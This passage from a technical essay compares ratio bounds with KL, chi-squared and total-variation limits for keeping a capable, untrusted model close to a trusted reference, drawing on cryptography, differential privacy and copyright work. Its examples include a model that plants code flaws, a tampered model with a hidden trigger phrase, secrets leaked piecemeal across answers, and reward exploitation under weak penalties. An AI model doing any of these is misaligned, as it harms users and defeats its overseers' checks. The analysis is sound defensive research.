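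Sabotage doesn't fit the assumption. A model that imitates the reference nine times out of ten and plants a flaw otherwise has a log-ratio near zero for most outputs and near 27 for the rest. Memorised text creates the same pattern. A tester can at least check the assumption for a given prompt, because computing a log-ratio requires only the two models' probabilities, not a judgment about harm. To confirm a δ of 0.000023 with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 130,000 draws from q, none with a log-ratio above the threshold.

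### A precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers have had to choose between the same measures when proving that digital signatures are secure, meaning that an attacker has almost no chance of forging one. Some schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) need random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, but computers store its probabilities with limited precision. The security proof for exact probabilities must therefore also hold for rounded ones.

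As with rare harms, a total variation bound helps only if δ is smaller than the tiny probability that the proof is about, whereas a ratio bound only multiplies that probability. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2018) compares the bounds for BLISS-IV, a signature scheme with a 192-bit security target. The scheme's stored probabilities need 192 bits of precision if the analysis uses total variation, and 97 if it uses KL divergence. With max-divergence, 57 bits are enough if the attacker sees at most 2⁴² signatures. Those signatures use about 2⁵⁶ rounded probabilities, and at 57 bits each rounding changes the ratio so little that the overall factor stays below 2.

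A max-divergence analysis sometimes requires more bits than a KL analysis. For BLISS-I, with its 128-bit target, the KL analysis requires 65 bits. The max-divergence analysis requires 79 if the attacker may see 2⁶⁴ signatures, because its factor grows with every sample.

Forgery is a search problem, in which the attacker must produce something rare. Encryption often has to withstand a different attack, in which the attacker sees an encrypted message and tries to tell which of two messages it contains. Security then depends on the difference between two probabilities: that the attacker answers "the first message" when that is correct, and that the attacker gives the same answer when it is wrong. Suppose both are 0.5 in the ideal scheme, so the attacker learns nothing. A ratio bound with R = 2 lets each take any value from 0 to 1 in the real scheme, so the attacker might always be right. A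 total variation bound of δ limits the difference to 2δ.

Bai and colleagues avoided this difficulty for problems where anyone with one sample can generate new samples of both kinds. The attacker's success rate can then be measured over repeated trials, which makes the multiplicative bound usable again.

A planted flaw or a leaked password resembles a forgery, because the harm comes from an output that the reference almost never produces. Detecting a change in a model's tone or average quality is closer to a distinguishing problem, which suits total variation.

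The classical security proof for Falcon, a signature scheme selected by the US standards agency, relies on Rényi divergence. Beckmann and Majenz (2026) explain in *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* that Falcon's sampler has a total variation distance of about 2⁻³⁴, or one in 17 billion, which is far too large for the usual proofs. They also show that no comparable multiplicative bound holds when an attacker can query a random function in quantum superposition, giving a counterexample in which the ratio of success probabilities grows exponentially. They therefore prove Falcon secure against such attackers by another route, replacing only the values used in signing.

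### Can a KL budget limit a powerful model's impact?

KL divergence has also attracted interest as a way to use a powerful model of unknown safety. The idea is to blend its token probabilities with those of a weaker, trusted model, giving the powerful model as much influence as possible while keeping the blend within K bits of the trusted model. Later events depend on the powerful model only through the blended output, so by the data-processing inequality, the distribution over possible futures also shifts by at most K bits. Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, also enforces a KL budget.

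That reasoning is valid, but the protection is weak. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe grows roughly in proportion to K and shrinks only logarithmically as the trusted model's risk falls. Security measures that make a catastrophe extremely unlikely with the weaker, trusted model therefore guarantee little about the blend.

The benefit may grow more slowly than the risk. If the average reward rises with the square root of K, doubling the gain requires four times the budget, which allows about four times the risk. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the square-root rule and proves that the best achievable gain under a KL penalty is exactly the penalty's weight times the Jeffreys divergence, KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q). The two results agree for very small budgets, because the two KL terms are then nearly equal and the weight is proportional to 1/√K. So the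 benefit grows more slowly than the risk at least when the budget is small.

The number of bits of divergence can also be a poor guide to impact. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient, and the trusted model would recommend each half the time. With one bit of divergence, the powerful model can recommend the wrong drug every time. A ratio bound with R = 2 also permits this, because doubling the trusted model's 50% risk gives 100%.

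### Penalties stronger than KL

Training usually penalises KL divergence rather than capping it. The objective is to maximise average reward minus β · KL(q‖p), where β weights the penalty. With KL measured in nats, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. If rewards range from 0 to r_max, an output can become up to e^(r_max/β) times as likely as under the reference. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, this factor is about 485 million.

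*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a second penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, defined there as half the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over outputs drawn from the reference. Limiting this divergence is equivalent to limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2. When both penalties have weight β, the best policy makes each output at most about 1 + r_max/β times as likely as the reference does. That limit is 21 in this example.

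Adding chi-squared helps because it makes the penalty for each extra unit of probability grow faster with the ratio. Under KL alone, this penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so a modest advantage in reward can outweigh it even at an enormous ratio. With chi-squared added, the penalty grows in proportion to the ratio, so a bounded reward can outweigh it only up to a moderate ratio, and the best policy satisfies a true ratio bound.

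In the earlier example of three answers, the harmful exploit had the highest reward and a reference probability of one in a billion. The table gives its probability under the best policy for each penalty.

| Weight β | KL penalty only | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 664 in a billion | 6 in a billion |
| 0.02 | 0.54% | 15 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 29 in a billion |

With KL only, the exploit appears occasionally at a weight of 0.02 and in nearly every answer at 0.01. Even at 0.02, the exploit is 5.4 million times as likely as under the reference, but the KL divergence is just 0.85 bits, which would give someone monitoring it little cause for alarm.

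Huang and colleagues tested their method, χPO, on summarisation. They compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with a built-in KL penalty. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO's summaries won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO's won 55.8%. At β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% and DPO won 14.7%. After four passes, the figures were 51.6% and 0.5%. The experiment measured the quality of summaries, so it provides little direct evidence about rare harms, but it shows that DPO's weaker penalty failed to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it learned. The ratio bound applies to the ideal policy, which actual training only approximates.

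Chi-squared divergence suits this problem because developers usually measure a reward model's errors on outputs from the reference p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under q exceeds the average error under p by at most the error's standard deviation under p times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² under p. If the order-2 Rényi divergence is limited to 3 bits, that square root is at most about 2.6.

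Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a related argument for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the measured reward correlates with the true reward under a base policy, as average speed correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. They then prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward under a chi-squared penalty. Their penalty compares how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choices of action. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF, penalties of this kind gave higher true reward than the usual ones. Chi-squared was also less sensitive than KL to the penalty's weight, and often achieved higher true reward.

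When rewards have no upper limit, a KL budget can fail to limit the average measured reward at all. Suppose the reference produces an output with a reward above t with probability 2^(−√t). K bits are enough to raise that probability to about K/√t, which adds roughly K · √t to the average reward. This gain grows without limit as t increases, even though the budget stays the same. Kwa and colleagues named this failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. Under an order-2 Rényi budget of D bits, the probability is at most √(2^D · 2^(−√t)), which falls much faster than t rises, so the gain stays finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves this for every order above 1 and a broad class of reward distributions, including this one. If high rewards are common enough under the reference, such as when their probability falls only as 1/t,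 the order-2 event bound no longer rules out unlimited gains.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a penalty that starts only when the ratio exceeds a chosen number M. The best policy under this penalty samples from the 1/M of reference outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions. Like any filter that accepts 1/M of the outputs, this policy satisfies a ratio bound with R = M.

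Sriraman and Block's practical version draws N answers from the reference and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 80 and M = 8, it chooses among the ten best. The limit on its ratio stays at M however many answers it draws. The common best-of-N method always returns the top answer, so its ratio can reach N and its guarantee weakens with every extra draw. When the reward model scores the answers, the ideal policy with M = 8 beats the reference in about 94% of comparisons. Sriraman and Block also prove that, when success is measured by winning such comparisons, the chi-squared approach can lose more than theirs by an arbitrarily large factor. For the three answers above, their ideal policy with M = 8 is the same as the best policy under a ratio bound with R = 8.

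## Is a ratio bound the same as differential privacy?

Differential privacy is a condition on programs that publish something computed from personal data. It compares the program's output with and without one person's record, using an inequality of the same form as the ratio bound. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains the aim with the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without this smoker's record, so taking part did the smoker no harm.

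Let M be a randomised program, which privacy researchers call a mechanism, and call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of outputs and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. If we write q for the distribution of M(D) and p for that of M(D′), this is a ratio bound with R = e^ε. An ε of 0.1 means R ≈ 1.11, an ε of 1 means R ≈ 2.7, and an ε of 5 means R ≈ 148. Mironov reads S as a set of bad outcomes, much like the harmful set U: someone who hands over a record makes the bad outcomes at most e^ε times as likely.

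Randomised response, a survey technique, is a simple case. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 0.75 and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so R = 3 and ε ≈ 1.1. If the odds that a person's true answer is yes were even beforehand, hearing "yes" raises them to 3 to 1.

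### Adding an allowance

Many mechanisms can't meet this condition for any ε. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with some disease and adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 2. One more patient shifts the whole curve by 1. Near the centre this hardly changes the probabilities, but far out in the tail the ratio grows without limit. Such extreme outputs are very rare, so privacy researchers often accept a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

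Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, this is the pure version. With ε = 0, the factor e^ε is 1, so the condition becomes q(S) ≤ p(S) + δ for every S, which is a total variation bound. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) relates that bound to an observer who sees one output and guesses which of the two datasets produced it. The observer's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 1 − δ.

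Between these two extremes, each R has a smallest allowance that makes the inequality true:

δ(R) = Σ max(0, q(y) − R · p(y)).

To see why, we can find the set A that maximizes q(A) − R · p(A). Adding an output y to A raises this value if q(y) is above R · p(y) and lowers it if q(y) is below. The maximizing set therefore contains exactly the outputs that break the ratio bound, and their total excess is δ(R). δ(R) equals the total variation distance at R = 1 and reaches zero at the smallest R for which the full ratio bound holds.

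The sum is known as the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(0, x − R) is flat up to R and then rises in a straight line. *Connect the Dots* (2022) calls δ(R) the hockey-stick curve. Privacy researchers more often plot it against ε and call it the privacy profile, a term that *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) credits to Balle and colleagues. At each ε, a mechanism's profile is the largest value over all neighbouring pairs, and the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when δ is at least that value.

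Here is the curve for the earlier three-program example, where p is 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and q is 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02. The last column is the resulting limit on the planted flaw's probability, R · 0.01 + δ(R).

| R | Excess from plain program | Excess from planted flaw | δ(R) | Limit on the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 11% |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 2% |
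| 1.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

The program with comments never contributes, because it is rarer under q. The curve drops steeply until R = 1.25, where the harmless change in style stops counting, and slowly after that, because only the flaw is left. All the rows hold for the same two models. Someone who knew only the total variation distance could guarantee no better than 17%, while the rows from 1.25 onwards give the true figure of 2%.

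We can't tell from where the curve starts whether it ever falls. As *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) notes, a total variation bound alone gives no (ε, δ) guarantee with a smaller δ, however large ε is. Some mechanisms have curves that never fall, but for the hospital's noisy count δ falls fast, from 0.20 at R = 1 to 0.007 at R = 2.7 and 0.000009 at R = 7.4.

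### Publishing one person's record

Suppose a mechanism picks one of the n people in a dataset at random and publishes that person's full record. Somebody loses all privacy every time it runs, but the mechanism can still satisfy (0, δ)-differential privacy with a small δ. Changing one record changes the output only if the mechanism picks that record, which happens with probability 1/n, so the total variation distance between the output distributions before and after the change is at most 1/n. With a million people, the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ equal to one in a million.

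A larger ε doesn't help here, because the published record has probability zero under the dataset that lacks it. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so δ(R) stays at 1/n for every R. Mironov writes that the standard advice is to choose δ far below 1/n to rule out such mechanisms. According to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), a fairly large ε can still give meaningful protection, but δ has to be very small.

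A single (ε, δ) pair can't show how badly protection fails in the cases that δ covers. Mironov contrasts a mechanism whose protection weakens gradually, so that some deniability always remains, with one that exposes the secret completely with probability δ. Both can satisfy the same (ε, δ) guarantee. The full curve of δ against ε distinguishes them, because as ε grows, δ keeps falling for the noisy count but stays flat for the published record.

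The same reasoning applies to rare harmful outputs, with requests in place of people. Suppose a model imitates the reference except that, on a random one in a million requests, it plants a flaw that the reference produces once in a billion. Its total variation distance from the reference is about one in a million, and allowing R = 8 only lowers the required δ to 0.99 in a million. If the model answers a million requests a day, about one user a day receives a program with the planted flaw. For severe harms, δ should therefore be far below one divided by the number of answers the model will give. With a baseline risk of one in a billion and R = 8, a δ of one in ten billion raises the limit on the risk from 8 to 8.1 in a billion, while a δ of one in a million raises it more than a hundredfold.

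### Two directions or one

The ratio bound on a model is one-sided, but differential privacy applies the limit in both directions, because either dataset can be D. In the example where the deployed model stopped writing comments, the ratio bound holds with R = 2. In the other direction, the reference writes comments 39% of the time and the deployed model never does, so no finite ε satisfies the limit. Anyone who sees a commented program knows for certain that the deployed model didn't write it. Such certainty is the harm differential privacy is meant to prevent when the two distributions stand for "your record was in the data" and "it wasn't", but it usually harms nobody when one of them is a safe model.

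Vyas and colleagues show how restrictive the extra direction can be, using a variant of the two models that copy from their own halves of the data. Suppose each model has memorised one text, which it prints in 1% of its answers and the other model prints in 0.01%. The combined model, which keeps only what both would write, has R ≈ 1.01 relative to either. But the two original models' probabilities for each text differ by a factor of 100, so any third model's probability must differ from at least one of theirs by a factor of 10 or more, in one direction or the other. A two-sided bound with R below 10 would therefore rule out every possible solution, including the combined model.

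### One reference or every pair of datasets

A ratio bound compares two particular models, whereas differential privacy constrains a training procedure on every pair of neighbouring datasets, including hypothetical ones. Differential privacy has the advantage of needing no trusted model, but it only limits the influence of a single record. If an attacker adds 20 files with the same vulnerability to the training data, each file can multiply the probability of the vulnerability by e^ε. At ε = 1, the total factor can be e²⁰, or about 485 million. A ratio bound relative to a model that never saw those files does not loosen as the number of files grows.

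The freedom to choose the reference can also be abused. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that a defendant in a copyright case could pick a different safe model for each prompt and each work, and that a defendant with more resources could build a safe model that makes its own product look better.

Differential privacy in training also covers the trained model, while a ratio bound covers only the model's outputs. The developer of a differentially private model can therefore publish its weights (the model's internal numbers) and let people query it as often as they like. Vyas and colleagues note that a model whose weights encode the entire training set violates differential privacy completely, but may never produce an output that resembles a protected work.

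Private prediction lies between these, applying the two-sided inequality to each output instead of the weights. According to Chen and colleagues, private training gives private outputs with the same ε, and private outputs give a ratio bound relative to a model that the same procedure trained without the record in question. Neither implication holds in reverse. In their experiments, they found private training an inefficient way to get the ratio bound. But they also observe that the published ratio guarantees for copyright run from about 10 to 1,000 bits, and it is unclear whether private training would still be worse if it were allowed a bound that loose.

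### How many bits matter?

If someone's record contains a diagnosis, R = 2, or one bit, may be enough to do harm, because it lets a model turn an even guess into a certain answer, as with the doctor's two drugs. The same factor is irrelevant to copying a long passage, since doubling a reference probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ only raises it to 2⁻⁴⁹⁹. Copyright law doesn't protect names, titles or short phrases anyway, as Vyas and colleagues point out. It also doesn't protect ideas, only the way a work expresses them.

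The ratio bound limits hidden messages but doesn't rule them out. Kalai and colleagues prove that an output satisfying their version of the bound reveals, on average, at most log(R + 1) bits about a secret that the safe models don't know. For R = 1,000 this is about 10 bits, which is far less than the 67 bits of the 20-digit card number in one of their experiments, but more than enough for a diagnosis.

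Kalai and colleagues call differential privacy similar in spirit to their own guarantee but technically different, because one adversarial model can drastically shift their output distribution. Their procedure combines several models, so the list of models is like a dataset in which each model is a record. Differential privacy would then require the output distribution to stay nearly the same whichever model we replaced, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we replace one of two models with a malicious one that gives all its probability to answers the other almost never produces. The procedure then finds no agreement and nearly always abstains. The total variation distance from its earlier behaviour is close to 1, which makes the malicious model's presence obvious, but no harmful answer has become more likely than the bound allows.

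### Near access-freeness in full

Near access-freeness, the copyright standard from which the ratio bound for generative models came, adds several parts to the basic inequality. Vyas and colleagues start with a set of protected works and a function called "safe". For each work C, this function returns a model, safe_C, trained without access to C. They also choose a measure of divergence, such as max-divergence. A model q is then k_x-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every work C in the set,

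divergence of q(· | x) from safe_C(· | x) ≤ k_x bits.

A model is k-near access-free if this condition holds on every prompt with k_x at most k. With max-divergence, the condition is a ratio bound with R = 2^(k_x) relative to a separate reference for each work.

C stands for a single work, not an artist's whole output, because nobody can own a style. The most direct choice of safe_C is a model trained on the whole dataset minus everything that contains C. Leaving out one file isn't enough if other files quote C at length. Another choice is a model trained only on data from before C existed.

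Near access-freeness differs from differential privacy in that the developer chooses the reference, the bound applies in one direction, and training needs no added randomness, because the developer can build a compliant model from ordinary ones. The legal reasoning is less secure than the mathematics. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from another source.

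### A near access-free model that copies

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still give users verbatim copies. (This is a different Cohen from the lead author of the work on reward-maximising agents.) The paper gives two constructions that exploit different gaps.

The first one uses the gap between k_x and k. Suppose a training procedure trains a model normally and also builds a lookup table that links a description of each work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, to the work's full text. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the text; otherwise it answers normally. The standard recipe of Vyas and colleagues would split the data in half, train one model on each half with this procedure, give each output the smaller of its two probabilities, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

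Suppose a user describes the ideas of a poem that is in the first half, and no other work matches the description.

1. The first model returns the poem with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0.
2. The second model has no entry for this prompt, so it answers normally. It gives the exact text of the poem a tiny probability, say 2⁻³⁰⁰.
3. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2⁻³⁰⁰ for the poem and 0 for every other output.
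4. Rescaling divides by the total, which is also 2⁻³⁰⁰. The combined model returns the poem with probability 1.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because its k_x depends on how much the two models agree on the prompt. Here they disagree so much that k_x is 300 bits. The upper bound on the probability of copying is then 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 1, which gives no protection. With a fixed limit such as 10 bits, the combined model would have to abstain almost always on this prompt, because the poem is the only output with nonzero probability under both models.

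This lookup table is artificial, but a model that has memorised a text behaves similarly. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. When the prompt was the original caption of a protected picture, a single attempt infringed 0.40% of the time, and keeping the closest match from many attempts raised this to 13.64%. With optimised prompts, the rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. The attack targeted a modified version of the protection algorithm, so Cohen treats the results as strong evidence, but not proof, that the original fails.

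A fixed k on every prompt still lets a user copy a work through repeated queries. In Cohen's second construction, the reference returns random bits that don't depend on any work. The deployed model treats the prompt as a position in its training data. With k = 8, it returns the eight bits stored there, which usually encode one character. The reference would produce those eight bits with probability 1/256, so R = 256, exactly the maximum the definition allows. After 600 queries, the user has a 600-character passage. At k = 0.1, the model can return the right value for each bit only 53.6% of the time, but the user can recover the whole passage with about 99% confidence by querying each bit about 4,000 times and taking a majority vote. This takes about 20 million queries, but copying remains possible for any positive k.

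### The clean room

Cohen calls a training procedure "tainted" if one fixed way of using its models extracts protected text from any dataset, given only the ideas of some work in that dataset. A user who extracts text this way can't be to blame, since nobody can know the works in every possible dataset. Any sensible definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted procedures, but near access-freeness doesn't.

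Cohen's replacement borrows from a practice in reverse engineering, where a team in a "clean room" receives a description of what a product does but never sees the product. For each work c, imagine the same user working with a model trained on the same data minus everything derived from c. The user is β-blameless if they have at most a β chance of producing something similar to c in that setting, or to any protected work that the data never drew on. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in training.) A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies a protected work with probability at most κ when using the real model. The bound applies to the finished work, after as many prompts and edits as the user likes, so repeated prompting no longer gets around it.

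Differential privacy gives this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any protected work. (Vyas and colleagues used the same word for a dataset free of unlicensed material.) Removing everything derived from c then removes at most one item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are neighbours. Whatever the user does with the model is further processing, which can't weaken the guarantee. For a single work, the risk is therefore at most e^ε · β + δ. Adding up over the N protected works behind the dataset, and including works outside it, gives

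κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The lookup table fails this test, because removing one poem changes the model's answer from certain to almost impossible.

With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, the formula multiplies the clean-room risk by about 30 million, so a user with a β of one in a billion could copy with a probability of up to 3%. With 20,000 works, the limit is 0.3%. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but at one in a million the formula guarantees nothing for either number of works. The rule about 1/n applies here too, since a δ of one in a million adds 0.2 to the limit for 200,000 works. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen regards the theorem as mostly of theoretical interest and considers a golden dataset hopeless for training a large model from scratch, though perhaps feasible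 for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

### Does the same problem affect other harms?

The inequality q(U) ≤ R · p(U) holds in both constructions. One makes R very large on a particular prompt, and the other splits the harm into pieces that are each common under the reference distribution. Both can also happen in settings other than copyright.

Suppose someone has tampered with a coding model so that it writes only flawed programs when a request contains a certain phrase. A developer combines it with a clean model by taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each program and rescaling them to sum to 1. The two models agree on ordinary requests, so the R measured in tests is close to 1. When a request contains the phrase, the tampered model writes only flawed programs, so the combined model always writes a flawed one, even if the clean model would do so only once in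 a billion times. An R measured on ordinary prompts, or averaged over them, therefore doesn't protect against a hidden trigger. The procedure has to enforce the same R on every prompt and abstain when it can't.

Asking many times matters much less for a planted flaw than for a leak, because a flaw does all its harm in one answer. If the baseline risk is one in a billion on every prompt, the earlier limit for R = 8, an average of 0.008 flawed programs in a million answers, holds whatever the users ask. If a model tries to reveal a ten-letter password in a single answer, R = 26 limits its chance of success to about 2 in ten trillion. But if it reveals one letter in each of ten answers, the reference has a one-in-26 chance of getting each letter right, so the same R = 26 lets the model reveal the entire password with certainty. To prevent a leak spread over several answers, the limit has to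 cover all of them together.

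## How can a model be made to satisfy a ratio bound?

Suppose a developer has a reference p and a more capable model m that nobody has good reason to trust. The developer can enforce a ratio bound without retraining either of them, using rejection sampling, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. The first step is to choose a number β, which caps how far m may exceed the reference on a single draw. (Earlier sections used β for a penalty weight and for a blameless user's risk. This is a third meaning.) For each prompt, a program then runs a loop:

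1. Draw an answer y from m.
2. Compute its probability under both models, m(y) and p(y).
3. Return the answer with probability min(1, β·p(y)/m(y)).
4. Otherwise, discard it and go back to step 1.

If m makes an answer at most β times as likely as p does, the program always accepts it. If m makes it 100·β times as likely, the program accepts it one time in a hundred. The program uses only the probabilities that m and p give the answer, not its content.

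### What comes out of the loop

On any one pass, the chance of drawing y and returning it is

m(y) · min(1, β·p(y)/m(y)) = min(m(y), β·p(y)).

In other words, the program clips m wherever it rises above β·p. Let Z be the sum of these clipped values over all outputs, which is the chance that a pass returns anything at all. The loop repeats until it returns something, so the final distribution is

q(y) = min(m(y), β·p(y)) / Z.

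The numerator is at most β·p(y), so q satisfies a ratio bound with factor β/Z. The loop takes 1/Z passes on average.

The result, q, is also within a total variation distance of 1 − Z from m, because m(y) is at least min(m(y), β·p(y)), which equals Z·q(y). So q(y) can exceed m(y) by at most (1 − Z)·q(y), and these excesses add up to at most 1 − Z.

In an example with β = 2, m sabotages its answer 30% of the time and the reference does so once in a million times.

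| Answer | Reference p | Capable model m | Ceiling 2·p | Clipped value | Final q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Detailed | 0.299999 | 0.5 | 0.599998 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| Sabotaged | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0000029 |

The clipped values add up to Z ≈ 0.7. Sabotage falls from 30% to about 3 in a million, and the model still tends to give detailed answers. Sabotage is 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86 times as likely as under the reference, rather than twice as likely, because the loop spreads the probability of the rejected answers over the accepted ones, including sabotage.

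A developer who wants a factor of exactly 2 can lower β to 1. The clipped values are then 0.2, 0.299999 and 0.000001, so Z = 0.5 and β/Z = 2. β/Z increases with β. It approaches 1 when β is very small, where q becomes the reference, and reaches the largest value of m(y)/p(y) when β is large enough that q becomes m. With a single reference, the developer can therefore get any factor between these two values.

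The number of discarded draws depends on which model makes them. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the loop that draws from the reference p instead of m and accepts with probability min(1, m(y)/(β·p(y))). It produces the same q but takes β/Z passes on average instead of 1/Z. Drawing from m therefore takes fewer passes when β is above 1 and more when β is below 1. In the table's example, drawing from m takes 1.43 passes on average and drawing from p takes 2.86.

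### Smooth or abrupt rejection

This loop is one of three methods that Vyas and colleagues introduced for copyright protection. They call it smooth-CP-k, where CP stands for copy protection and k is the base-2 logarithm of β. It also works with several references if p(y) is taken to be the smallest probability any of them gives to y.

CP-k, a simpler version, always accepts an answer if its log-ratio is at most k and always rejects it otherwise. The guarantee has the same form, β divided by the share of draws accepted. In the table's example at β = 2, CP-k rejects every sabotaged answer, so it does even better than clipping.

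But a strict cutoff can weaken the guarantee. At β = 1, CP-k also rejects every detailed answer, because m makes those 1.67 times as likely as the reference does. Only 20% of draws pass, so the guaranteed factor rises from 2.86 to 5, whereas clipping at β = 1 lowered it to 2. The actual largest ratio under CP-k at β = 1 is only 1.43, but a developer who can't list every output has to rely on the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median log-ratio, so that half the draws pass and the rejections add only one bit to the bound.

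Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator. They added many copies of two images to a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. These copies stood in for copyrighted works and made up about 2% of the enlarged set. They trained one model on the full set and two more on separate halves, each containing only one of the two duplicated images. The full model often reproduced both images. With the models trained on halves as references and k = 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the full model's pictures, and none of 2,000 pictures that passed was a copy.

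A bound of 500 bits worked, even though it allows a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, because the log-ratios fell into two well-separated groups and all the pictures in the higher group were copies. Any threshold between the groups would have removed them. The bound may also be a useful guarantee by itself, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a given picture would produce it, pixel for pixel, with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying by 2⁵⁰¹ still leaves less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But that estimate covers only exact copies. A copyright claim requires only substantial similarity, and there are vastly more near copies than exact ones.

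Part of the 500 bits comes from the type of model. The experiment used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. Many paths can lead to the same picture, and their total probability is hard to compute, so the program compares the probabilities of entire paths instead. By the data-processing inequality, the resulting bound also holds for the pictures, but it may be much looser than necessary. Language models don't have this problem, because the sequence of tokens they generate is itself the output, so its probability can be computed directly.

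### Total variation as the price of a ratio bound

The third method, CP-Δ, is the recipe behind the combined models in earlier sections. It needs no separate capable model, only two models trained on separate halves of the data, with output distributions p₁ and p₂. If every copyrighted work appears in only one half, then for each work at least one of the two models has never seen it. With Z again standing for the sum of the numerators, the combined model's distribution is

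q(y) = min(p₁(y), p₂(y)) / Z.

Its ratio bound depends only on how far apart the two models are, and the proof takes a few lines.

For any two numbers a and b, |a − b| = a + b − 2·min(a, b). Put a = p₁(y) and b = p₂(y), and add up over all outputs. The left side becomes twice the total variation distance. On the right, each distribution adds up to 1, and the smaller values add up to Z. So

2·TV(p₁, p₂) = 2 − 2·Z, or Z = 1 − TV(p₁, p₂).

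Since min(p₁(y), p₂(y)) is at most p₁(y) and at most p₂(y), the combined model satisfies a ratio bound relative to both of them, with factor

R = 1 / (1 − TV(p₁, p₂)).

A small total variation distance is a weak guarantee against rare harms, but here the distance between the two models determines the ratio bound R, and even a large distance can give a small R. Models 0.01 apart give R ≈ 1.01, and models 0.5 apart give R = 2. At a distance of 0.9, where their output distributions overlap very little, R is still only 10. R becomes too large to be useful only when the distance is very close to 1, as it was with the lookup table that returned a poem.

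Vyas and colleagues illustrate the case of 0.5 with two models that each print a different memorised text half the time and otherwise draw from the same harmless distribution. The combined model never prints either text and is twice as likely as either original to produce any given harmless output.

No model that always answers can achieve a smaller factor than this. If q(y) ≤ R·p₁(y) and q(y) ≤ R·p₂(y) for every y, then q(y) ≤ R·min(p₁(y), p₂(y)). Summing over all outputs gives 1 ≤ R·(1 − TV), so R is at least 1/(1 − TV) for any choice of β.

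Chen and colleagues encountered this floor when they ran CP-k on a small model that predicts the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They tried thresholds of 7, 5, 3 and 1. At a threshold of 1, the bound achieved was above 1 on most prompts. They conclude that the distance between the two safe models ultimately determines the guarantee, and that a stricter guarantee requires more randomness. For instance, raising the sampling temperature evens out the models' token probabilities and brings the two distributions closer together, though it presumably reduces quality somewhat.

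CP-Δ itself seems to reduce quality only a little. In total variation, its output is never further from either half-model than the half-models are from each other. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on web text and applied the formula to each token. For the larger pair, with 350 million parameters each, the prediction loss improved slightly, from 3.2 to 3.16, possibly because combining models averages out some of their errors. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on all the data, since the developer gives up that model by using CP-Δ. In the Stack Overflow experiment, the full model had a test loss of 3.45 and the combined model 3.50. The model in that experiment had only four million parameters, so the gap could be different at the scale of current systems.

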